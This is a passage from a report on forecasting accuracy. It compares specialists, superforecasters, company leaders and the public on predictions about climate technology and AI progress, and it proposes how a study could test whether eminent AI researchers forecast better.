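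The results on climate technology make that explanation more plausible. The specialists expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. In both fields, the specialists predicted more progress than the superforecasters did, so their forecasts were more accurate only where the technology advanced quickly.

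The same caution applies to Todd's finding that company leaders came closest over the past 18 months. He suggests that a reader would have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months. Todd was probably too optimistic about the revenue of the leading AI companies. Most forecasters, including him, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

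Two simple rules did better than the typical specialist or superforecaster in the tournament. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. They did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. This shows that a high overall score can come from questions on which very little happened, but it is not a reason to use the rules for advanced AI. Members of the public scored far below both specialists and superforecasters. As in DellaVigna and Pope's study, the gap between the public and well-informed people was much larger than any gap among the well-informed.

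The organisers also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100 were all close to zero. So even if a pollster found that eminent researchers were better at predicting benchmarks, the pollster could not assume that their opinions about catastrophe were more reliable too.

One question from the tournament will test opinions about advanced AI more directly. It asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The question will have a clear answer because one philosopher is the judge, but participants had to predict his opinion as well as how the technology would develop.

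By 2026 the superforecasters on the LEAP panel had become slightly more optimistic than the experts on several questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the superforecasters' median year for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

In a survey in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which meant that most of the progress both groups had expected for the year had already happened.

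Superforecasters are the specialists in forecasting. ForecastBench compares their accuracy with that of AI systems, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes median forecasts of when AI would overtake them. The median was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. Parity falls short of overtaking them, but the superforecasters' date looks the most realistic of the three.

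### Eminent and ordinary AI researchers

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how accurately eminent and ordinary AI researchers forecast the same questions, scored after the answers were known. In the work discussed above, Burgman's participants and DellaVigna and Pope's academics worked in other fields, the tournament compared specialists with superforecasters, and Todd compared experts as a group with company leaders and the public.

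The institute could start with LEAP, which already has dated forecasts, rules for deciding outcomes, and citation counts for its computer scientists. But it would need many more computer scientists. If eminence helped AI researchers as much as status seemed to help Burgman's participants, a study would need about 215 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With LEAP's 76, it would have that chance only if the correlation between eminence and accuracy were about 0.32 or higher. Nearly all of the 76 are prominent, so the study would mostly compare eminent researchers with very eminent ones.

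AI Impacts surveyed a wider range of researchers. Its 2023 survey asked when AI would reach specific milestones, such as building a payment processing website, and some of those forecasts should be ready to score. The published breakdown of forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by citations covers 229 people, just over the number needed, but each person may have been asked about only some of the milestones.

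A study that compares researchers' past forecasts should include milestones that AI failed to reach on time as well as those it reached early. Otherwise the highest scores would go to the researchers who expected the fastest progress, whether or not they had any special insight. The study should also score short-range and long-range forecasts separately.
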